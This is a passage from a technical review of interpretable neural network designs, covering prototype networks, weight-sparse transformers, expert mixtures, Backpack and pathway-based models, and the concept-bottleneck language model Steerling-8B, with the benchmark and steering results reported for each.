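Other repairs are meant to bring the network's similarity scores closer to human judgments. The simplest is to train on the kinds of variation that people ignore. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random training images from all species, accuracy was 75 to 78% whether or not the test images were compressed, and the similarity scores became more stable. Training on deliberately misleading noise cut the success rate of their other attack from 99.5% to 34%, but reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%.

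During training, PIPNet receives two altered versions of the same image, and a penalty pushes matching patches towards the same prototype. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers, each of which is the patch's score for one prototype. The scores for a patch add up to 1, which encourages each patch to belong to a single prototype. PIPNet doesn't store prototypes as separate lists of numbers, so there is nothing to replace with a training patch. People learn what a prototype means by looking at the training images in which its score is highest.

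People can also give feedback directly. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) uses human ratings to train a model that predicts how good a prototype is, then moves low-rated prototypes towards patches with better predicted ratings. This gradual adjustment usually fails to improve the very worst prototypes, so the method also reselects prototypes and retrains the network. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users guide how to split prototypes that mix several things. In a test with artificial birds, it split one such prototype into one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone.

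Few of these projects check the result with new human judgements. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that, averaged over five datasets, its prototypes resemble the input images 17% more closely than those of the best earlier design. It measures resemblance with LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic scores designed to agree with human perception. It describes them as imperfect substitutes for people, so a network could do well on both and still produce matches that people reject.

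### Exact localisation

Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet makes the marked region accurate by taking patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each patch depends on a smaller area of the image, and calculating exactly which pixels that area contains. Changing a pixel outside that area can't change the patch's score.

To compare the exact regions with the stretched map, the researchers started with an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in the order of importance each method estimated. With one backbone, the prototype's similarity returned to its original level after they restored 13% of the pixels using the exact regions, compared with 84% using the stretched map.

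The guarantee is most useful when the area is small, because a region that covers half the photograph is still exact but too large to single out a part of a bird. Smaller areas somewhat reduce accuracy, however. PixPNet identified 75.3% of birds in uncropped photographs when its patches depended on 9.7% of the image on average, 79.8% when they depended on 52.5%, and 81.8% when they could depend on the whole image.

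Sacha and colleagues keep the full backbone and train it to rely less on distant pixels. Their program passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. It also hides random rectangles in the training images. When they then attacked pixels outside the box, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by 1.7% instead of 23.7%, and it was no less accurate on unaltered images. ProtoPool improved much less, with similarity falling by 8.4% instead of 11.2%. Unlike PixPNet, this method offers no guarantee. Neither method makes a prototype look more like the region it matches, so an exactly marked region can still show a match that makes no sense to a person.

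### One family on common metrics

These experiments use different backbones, datasets and measures, so their results are hard to combine. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of open problems with prototype networks, lists the lack of standardised evaluation as one of them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet under the same conditions, along with a ProtoPNet pruned of prototypes that seemed to represent background. All the networks had the same type of backbone and the same 7 by 7 grid.

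The comparison covered four datasets: birds, cars, animals whose backgrounds differed between training and testing, and animals that the networks had to describe with 49 visible attributes such as stripes. Besides accuracy, the researchers used 22 measures of interpretability in five groups, which assess whether the highlighted pixels account for the score, whether prototypes withstand small changes to the image, whether they differ from one another, whether they stay on the object, and how many the network uses. The table shows accuracy and the average number of active prototypes per image. A prototype counts as active if it scores at least a tenth as high as the strongest one.

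| Dataset | Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| | Active prototypes | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Cars | Accuracy | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| | Active prototypes | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| Animals, new backgrounds | Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| | Active prototypes | 16 | 3 | 71 |
| Animal attributes | Accuracy | 43.9% | 46.3% | 62.4% |
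| | Active prototypes | 184 | 88 | 70 |

PIPNet was the most accurate of the three on every dataset. It also had the most distinct prototypes and was the most robust to small changes, as expected, since its training targets such changes. Schlinge and colleagues call it the most interpretable.

Other measures rank the networks differently. PIPNet had by far the most active prototypes on the animals with new backgrounds, although it had the fewest on the other datasets. This reversal was due more to the set-up than to the networks, because ProtoPNet and ProtoPool had only 50 prototypes each on the animal dataset, while PIPNet started with 2,048 on every dataset and always ended up with about 70 active ones. On birds, ProtoPool had the fewest prototypes in total, 205 against PIPNet's 858, but more of them were active in each image. ProtoPNet's highlighted regions overlapped least with the background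 and ProtoPool's the most, probably because backgrounds are easy for classes to share.

The gap between two models also depends on the measure. On animal attributes, PIPNet beat ProtoPNet by 18.5 points in accuracy but by only 2.7 points in F1 score.

On bird images, pruning removed only about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which suggests that the prototypes removed as background had been contributing to correct answers. No network's prototypes consistently matched a single part of the bird. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype meant from one image, but the closest training image then suggested a different meaning.

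Identical test conditions don't suit every design equally well. PIPNet originally used a 28 by 28 grid, and all three networks were less accurate here than in their original publications. Some measures also don't apply to all three networks. For example, distances between stored prototypes are meaningless for PIPNet. The evaluation involved no human participants, so it can't show whether PIPNet's matches look more convincing than those that workers rejected in the study by Davoodi and colleagues.

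ProtoPNet ranked first of five in a test where people had to predict decisions, last of four in a test that changed pixels outside the box, and first of three at keeping its highlighted regions off the background. So even within one family, evidence that one network is more interpretable than another applies only to the measure and dataset used. For example, PIPNet gives shorter explanations than ProtoPNet on the bird data, but on the animals with new backgrounds it has more than four times as many active prototypes to read.

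## Sparse and modular networks

Sparse and modular networks change the backbone itself, whereas concept bottlenecks and prototype networks put readable units after an opaque one. Sparse and modular designs limit which parts of the network can affect each other, or how many can be active at once. Designers hope this will lead each part to do one recognisable job. In most of these sparse and modular designs, nobody chooses the job in advance, so a person has to work it out from examples.

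Sparse and modular networks address polysemanticity, where a single neuron (one unit in a layer) responds to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so nobody could tell from its activity alone which of the two was in the picture.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Later layers can detect a concept by adding up the activations of its two neurons. The sum is 2 if the concept is present and at most 1 if only a different one is. Each neuron then responds to three concepts that may have nothing in common. The scheme fails if two concepts with no shared neuron appear together, because all four neurons are then active and all six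 concepts seem present. But if concepts rarely coincide, the benefit of representing more of them outweighs these errors.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to discourage this sharing by removing most of a language model's connections. They used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them.

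The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. They start by keeping all the weights and gradually reduce the number, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if it becomes useful. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. The researchers deliberately keep one table dense, which adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the latest token. The sparse weights then don't have to store common pairs, and anyone can look up an entry in the table.

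Even a sparse model contains far more than any single behaviour needs. The researchers therefore wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit consists of nodes, which are single neurons or single channels that a layer reads or writes, and of the non-zero weights between them. The search works as follows:

1. Every node gets a switch. A node that is off stays frozen at its average value, whatever the input.
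2. The program adjusts the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. Since the switches jump between on and off, as rules do, the program borrows the slope of a smooth curve to adjust them.
3. It looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed error, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the final token. If the opening mark gets 90% of the attention, and the second signal is +2 there and zero elsewhere, the final token receives +1.8, which makes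 a double closing mark more likely. If the opening mark is single, the final token receives −1.8, which makes a single closing mark more likely.

That circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to check one by one.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. If this description is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error in the complete model is better evidence of understanding the circuit than a clear diagram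 of it.

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task error in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task. The bracket circuit was less clean than the one for quotation marks. Its main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217.

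Keeping fewer weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. A wider network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside "that we put up with because it makes the circuits really clean".

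To get around this drawback, the team proposes using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with bridges, small components that convert the channels of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. Training also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to that for a single one and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are promising, but this method makes the sparse model a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, and two edits provide little evidence of how much of the dense model it explains.

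### Sparse weights and misleading circuits

A circuit can be small and readable without describing what the complete model does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This task was harder than the real one of choosing "he" or "she", which needed about 10 nodes, but the search still assembled a circuit for something there was no reason for the model to learn.

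In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". During the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that nearly always failed. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the complete model.

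A researcher replying to Drori suggested as an explanation that a search with so many nodes to choose from can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful, so the OpenAI circuits may be more reliable than Drori's. Drori attributes the problem to the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The distinction matters because Rudin's objection to imitations applies to a pruned circuit, which is a simplified copy, whereas the sparse weights are the model's actual computation.

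Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied whether single weights, rather than circuits, have a describable use. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for recognising such places. For instance, zeroing one weight in the OpenAI model affected predictions at the words "import" and "from".

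They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. The table shows how many of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Training text | Weights | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
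| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Varied text | Dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85% of the sampled weights in either sparse model still had no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a use that the rules couldn't express, since rules could refer only to nearby tokens. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what the weight computes.

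### Many small experts

A mixture of experts divides a layer into separate small networks and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. Most mixture-of-experts language models use this division to save computation, and an expert may handle many unrelated subjects. Two designs are intended to make the division easier to interpret.

Park, Ahn and colleagues introduced MONET in *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers* (2024). Each layer of MONET has 262,144 experts. Storing them separately would take too much memory, so MONET assembles each expert from one of 512 first halves and one of 512 second halves, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations.

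A person can guess an expert's subject from the tokens that activate it. The designers switched experts off to remove knowledge of a particular subject or programming language while largely preserving the rest. Switching an expert off at the router is more precise than changing its weights, because each half belongs to 512 experts and changing it would alter them all. But nothing in the design corrects a wrong guess about an expert's subject.

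MoE-X, introduced in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), is designed so that people can interpret its individual neurons. A mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide layer in which all the neurons of the unchosen experts are zero. With 100 experts of 1,000 neurons each and two in use, at most 2,000 of 100,000 neurons can be active. MoE-X reduces this further by using ReLU inside the experts and a router that favours experts predicted to have few active neurons. A person can inspect the remaining neurons and set any of them to zero. The researchers tested MoE-X on chess and ordinary text, and reported that it predicted text better than GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and that its units were more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activity of a trained model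 as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

### Fixed sense vectors

Backpack language models restrict the last step of the computation instead. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues gave every token in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, lists of numbers that stay the same in every sentence. An ordinary transformer reads the text and decides only how much weight each sense receives. The output is the weighted sum:

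*o* = Σⱼ Σₗ *α*ⱼₗ *s*ₗ(*x*ⱼ)

Here *s*ₗ(*x*ⱼ) is sense *l* of the token at position *j*, and *α*ⱼₗ is its nonnegative weight. Another fixed linear calculation turns *o* into a score for every possible next token.

Because everything after the weights is linear, each sense makes a fixed contribution that the context can only scale. Suppose one sense of "nurse" adds 1.5 to the score of "she" and 0.3 to that of "he" at full weight. With a weight of 0.4, it adds 0.60 and 0.12, a difference of 0.48 in favour of "she". No context can make this sense raise the score of "he" more than that of "she", and deleting it reduces the difference between the two scores by exactly 0.48.

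A person can read a sense by listing the tokens it promotes most, and a single edit to a sense applies in every sentence. Hewitt and colleagues reduced gender bias by turning down one sense of occupation names. They also altered the senses of "MacBook" so that the model associated it with HP instead of Apple.

Nobody assigns meanings to the senses, and they don't have to match dictionary entries. The transformer that sets the weights is as opaque as any other, so a reader can see what a sense does but not why it received so much weight. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as a standard transformer with 124 million, which suggests that the design needs moderately more parameters to perform as well at that scale.

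### Wiring taken from biology

Designers of biologically informed networks decide in advance what the parts represent. P-NET, which Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues described in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021), predicts whether a prostate tumour is at an advanced stage. It uses data on mutations and on extra or missing copies of genes. Each gene has its own node, which connects only to the biological pathways listed for that gene in Reactome, a public database. These pathways connect to broader ones. Researchers can see which genes and pathways most influenced a prediction, although P-NET measures this influence with a post-hoc method. They can also remove a node and observe the effect.

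The wiring determines which inputs can reach a node, but not what the node computes from them. Suppose the node for DNA repair receives genes A, B and C. The network is trained only to make correct predictions about tumours, so the node can compute any function of the three that helps, and it keeps its name whichever function it computes. It might use only B, and for a reason unrelated to repair. If B also belongs to the cell-cycle pathway, the network can send the same information through either node or split it between them, just as an additive model can split an effect between two correlated columns.

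Experiments support this concern. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) found that retraining such networks from different random starts changed which nodes looked important. Nodes with many connections also tended to look important because of the network's structure. *Sparsity is all you need* (2025) compared pathway-based networks with versions that used random pathway information, and the random versions generally predicted as well. The accuracy benefit may therefore come from having few connections, regardless of what they represent. To ensure that a node represents its pathway, designers would need something like concept labels, such as laboratory measurements of the pathway's activity.

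### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

All these designs assume that ordinary networks are too tangled to read directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata helped establish that assumption with early work on InceptionV1, but now thinks the evidence was misread. For example, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

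InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with other researchers' architectural improvements, which were designed to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one type, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

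Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most apparent mixtures of jobs develop step by step. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included.

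A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. That test is fairly easy because the alternative was random text, which a description as loose as "geography" could often rule out. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activity predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

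Some neurons respond to unrelated inputs but have a single effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe one that responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so readable neurons don't make each fact easy to locate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

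Critics mainly object to how far Cammarata takes the argument. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. Within the 2.9% error increase, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. In two mixtures of experts, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping similar tokens without the router made the neurons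 look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. It would be sensible to run it there and on MoE-X.

If Cammarata is right, sparse designs lose much of their original justification, because ordinary neurons mostly have clear meanings already. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, similarly finds that circuits built from ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. But in the experiments by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, hardly any single weight in a dense model had a describable use. Neurons can still be readable in such a model, because thousands of weights that mean nothing individually can add up to a neuron with one clear function. Such a neuron may be easy to name, but explaining its response means tracing those thousands of weights, compared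 with 41 connections for all four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit.

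## Concept bottlenecks in language models

In most sparse and modular networks, people have to work out what the parts mean after training. The parts of a concept bottleneck are named before training, but the design is hard to adapt from pictures to text, because a language model has to choose among thousands of tokens at every position. The concepts "football" and "neutral tone" help to predict that "The goalkeeper dived to her" won't continue with "oven". They don't help to predict that "left" could come next and "the" could not, because that depends on grammar. A list of topics also leaves out names, spelling and exact wording.

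Barbiero and colleagues point out that because a network computes its concept scores from its internal features, the scores can't contain more information about the next token than the features do, and they usually contain less. In their experiment, a small language model that could use only 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a tenfold increase is like going from 5 possible tokens to 50.

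CB-LLM, an earlier concept bottleneck language model by Sun and colleagues, used concepts that ChatGPT had defined for particular datasets, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider such lists far too narrow for a model that also has to handle code, mathematics and scientific writing. Their list of more than 33,000 concepts should cover more, but it still leaves gaps, so they add a residual pathway.

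### When the residual does a concept's work

A residual pathway lets the model use information that no concept covers, but it can also carry information that the concepts do cover. Suppose that a model's score for the token "goal" is the sum of a contribution from the concept "football" and one from the residual, and that the score should be 3 points higher in texts about football. The residual comes from the same internal features as the concept score, so it can detect football too. Training could produce any of these three models:

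| Concept adds | Residual adds | Total | Total after a user sets "football" to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All three make the same predictions, so training on prediction error does not favor the first. In the third, the concept score may be perfectly accurate but has no effect on the output. Barbiero and colleagues add that the residual can learn the task first if it has an easier clue, and then the concept part stops learning.

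### How Steerling-8B learns its concepts

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, was the largest concept-based model available in June 2026, according to Barbiero and colleagues. It generates text by diffusion, filling in a block of 64 blank tokens one at a time, beginning with the one it predicts with the highest confidence.

Madsen and colleagues first had to label the training text with concepts:

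1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. An existing language model gave each passage 10 to 15 tags for features such as topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. With a few fixed labels for matters such as tone, the final list has 33,732 concepts.
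3. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and ran it on all 11 billion passages of the training text.

The labels are imperfect. On passages that the smaller model had not seen, another language model rated the relevance of its labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from the tags. Nine human annotators, who saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages, found a recognisable concept in 55% of their ratings. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, but the researchers didn't test what Steerling's own concept scores respond to.

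### Three parts that always add up

An ordinary language model ends with a list of numbers, *h*, which a linear layer turns into a score for every token. Steerling splits this list into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The known part, *k*, is a sum of vectors, one for each of the 33,732 supervised concepts, weighted by the concepts' scores. The part *u* has the same form but uses about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without supervision. The residual, *ε*, is what remains of *h* after subtracting *k* and *u*. Because the last layer is linear, each part's contribution to every token's score can be calculated exactly.

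This exactness doesn't guarantee that the concept scores are right, because the residual offsets any error in them. Suppose *h* is (3, 1), *k* is (2, 0) and *u* is (0.5, 0.5), so the residual is (0.5, 0.5). If the concept scores were badly wrong and *k* were (0, 2), the residual would become (2.5, −1.5) and the sum would still be (3, 1). The model would make the same prediction with a different explanation.

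The training program therefore has several ways of making the concepts do more of the work:

- It penalises wrong concept scores. The labels apply to whole passages, so it combines the scores of the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
- It trains *u* to match what is left of *h* after subtracting the correct known concepts, and penalises correlation between *u* and *k*.
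- It randomly blanks out 10% of the residual, and later 30%, so that the model can't rely on it.
- To limit leakage, it at first replaces the predicted concept scores with the true labels, then gradually stops doing so.

At the end of this training, the two concept parts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. But this figure includes unsupervised concepts as well as named ones. If the known part contributed 1 point, the unsupervised part 6 and the residual 1, the figure would be 87.5%, although only an eighth of the total would come from named concepts.

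Leaving out the residual would automatically raise the figure to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this in models with about 1 billion parameters, but kept the residual because the loss of capability was too large. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since a model may need the residual for some tasks and not for others. Neither test removed the unsupervised concepts.

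### Training and accuracy

The first stage of training used 1.2 trillion tokens and took 320 processors about 21 days. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked halfway through and then fell because the program blanked out too much of the text. The model was also weak at mathematics and code. A second stage of 150 billion tokens used fewer blanks and more mathematics and code, which raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

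Madsen and colleagues compared the result with six older open models of similar size, each trained with about 2 to 16 times as much computation. The last column is the average of the six benchmarks other than GSM8K.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
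| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling's average is about 11% below the average of its peers. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of GSM8K, and it has the lowest combined score on the other six benchmarks. The gap is wider for the version that Guide Labs tuned to follow instructions, which averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for DeepSeek and 51.7 to 55.4% for LLaMA3, LLaDA and OLMo 2.

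These models differ in their training data and amount of computation, so the table can't show how much the concept parts reduce performance. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept parts, over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the concept parts reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across this range. The concept parts make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. However, the small concept models also had a residual, so the experiment shows that adding concepts reduces performance only slightly, but not that a model can do without the residual.

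### Attribution and steering

Steerling can relate any passage it generates to concepts, to the prompt and to its training text. The concept attribution is part of the computation. After the second stage, the model uses only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unsupervised concepts at each position, so a token's score is the sum of at most 160 concept contributions plus the residual's contribution.

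To attribute its output to parts of the prompt, Steerling uses the post-hoc method Integrated Gradients, with a blank token as the starting point. Diffusion training regularly includes blank tokens, unlike the training of an ordinary language model, so the starting point resembles inputs Steerling was trained on. To attribute output to training text, Steerling searches for passages with similar internal representations. Madsen and colleagues state that this similarity doesn't prove the passages influenced the output.

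A user steers the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers of the backbone. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers steered towards them. The second stage therefore included four short phases that trained the model to respond to steering.

The researchers tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The second stage raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality score from 0.97 to 1.06. Naming and describing the concept in the first-stage model's prompt, instead of steering, gave a lower concept score (0.91) but a higher quality score (1.59). On a combined score that penalises a low value on either measure, prompting the first-stage model got 1.156 and steering the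 second-stage model got 1.148.

### How many concepts does the output depend on?

Two groups outside Guide Labs have tested Steerling-8B. Both most likely used the base model whose weights Guide Labs had already released, which was not yet tuned to follow instructions. That model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the total at the end of the second training stage.

In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues measured how far Steerling's predictions depend on its supervised concepts. They calculated how small changes in the input would affect the final list of numbers and the concept scores. Their measure is 0 if every change that affects the output also affects at least one of the chosen concepts, and 1 if the output and the concepts respond to unrelated changes. It was below 0.1 when they included the 500 or so most active concepts, about 1.5% of the supervised concepts. They concluded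 that next-token prediction depends almost entirely on these concepts. The written reasoning of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5, scored above 0.8.

The conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The researchers left the unsupervised concepts out of the computation, so they did not measure how much the complete model relies on them. The measure also can't establish that the scores cause the output, because it only detects whether the two change together. Suppose a network has two features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and two concepts with scores *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *z*₁ − *z*₂, and the residual alone computes the output, 3*z*₁. Any change that affects the output also affects at least one of the scores, so the measure is 0, but setting the scores by hand would not change the output.

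Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the measure showed that the output depended on exactly those 16, but the predictions got worse.

### Correcting medical errors through concepts

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful output to the concepts behind it and suppressing them. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether changing concept scores could correct a different kind of error, the failure to recognise medical emergencies. Of the 400 patient cases used, 144 involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling detected 51 of these and raised a false alarm in about 30% of the harmless cases.

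For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between detected and missed hazards, and replaced those scores with fixed values. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. Steerling had originally detected 47 of them and missed 85.

| Change to the scores | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
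| Hazard concepts set to a high value typical of detected hazards | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Every change in the table reduced the number of correct detections, and the hazard concepts did no better than random ones. The best of the five fixed values from 0 to 1 was 0, which switches the hazard concepts off. The concepts therefore affected the answers, but not in a way that matched their supposed connection with hazards.

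Basu and colleagues tested one way of using the concepts. They chose concepts by statistics instead of by name, and changed the scores directly, whereas Madsen and colleagues add vectors to the backbone. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% of them under medicine. A base model is also a poor choice for answering medical questions. Still, anyone trying to repair an error by editing concept scores would have the same difficulty finding the right ones. Basu and colleagues had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, by adding a direction extracted from its hidden states after training. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections.

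### Protecting the concepts from the residual

Barbiero and colleagues propose two conditions that would prevent a residual from replacing a concept's contribution to the prediction. Let *F*(*c*) be the concept part's prediction and *f* the complete model's.

Isolation means that the residual has no influence on how the concept part learns. The training program adjusts the concept part only to reduce that part's own error, while the residual learns to correct the concept part's predictions. Switching off the residual after training therefore leaves the same concept model as training without a residual. In the football example, the concept part has to learn to add 3 points by itself, which leaves nothing for the residual to add.

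Consistency means that changing the concept scores from *c* to *c*′ has the same effect on the complete model as on the concept part alone:

*f*(*c*′) − *f*(*c*) = *F*(*c*′) − *F*(*c*)

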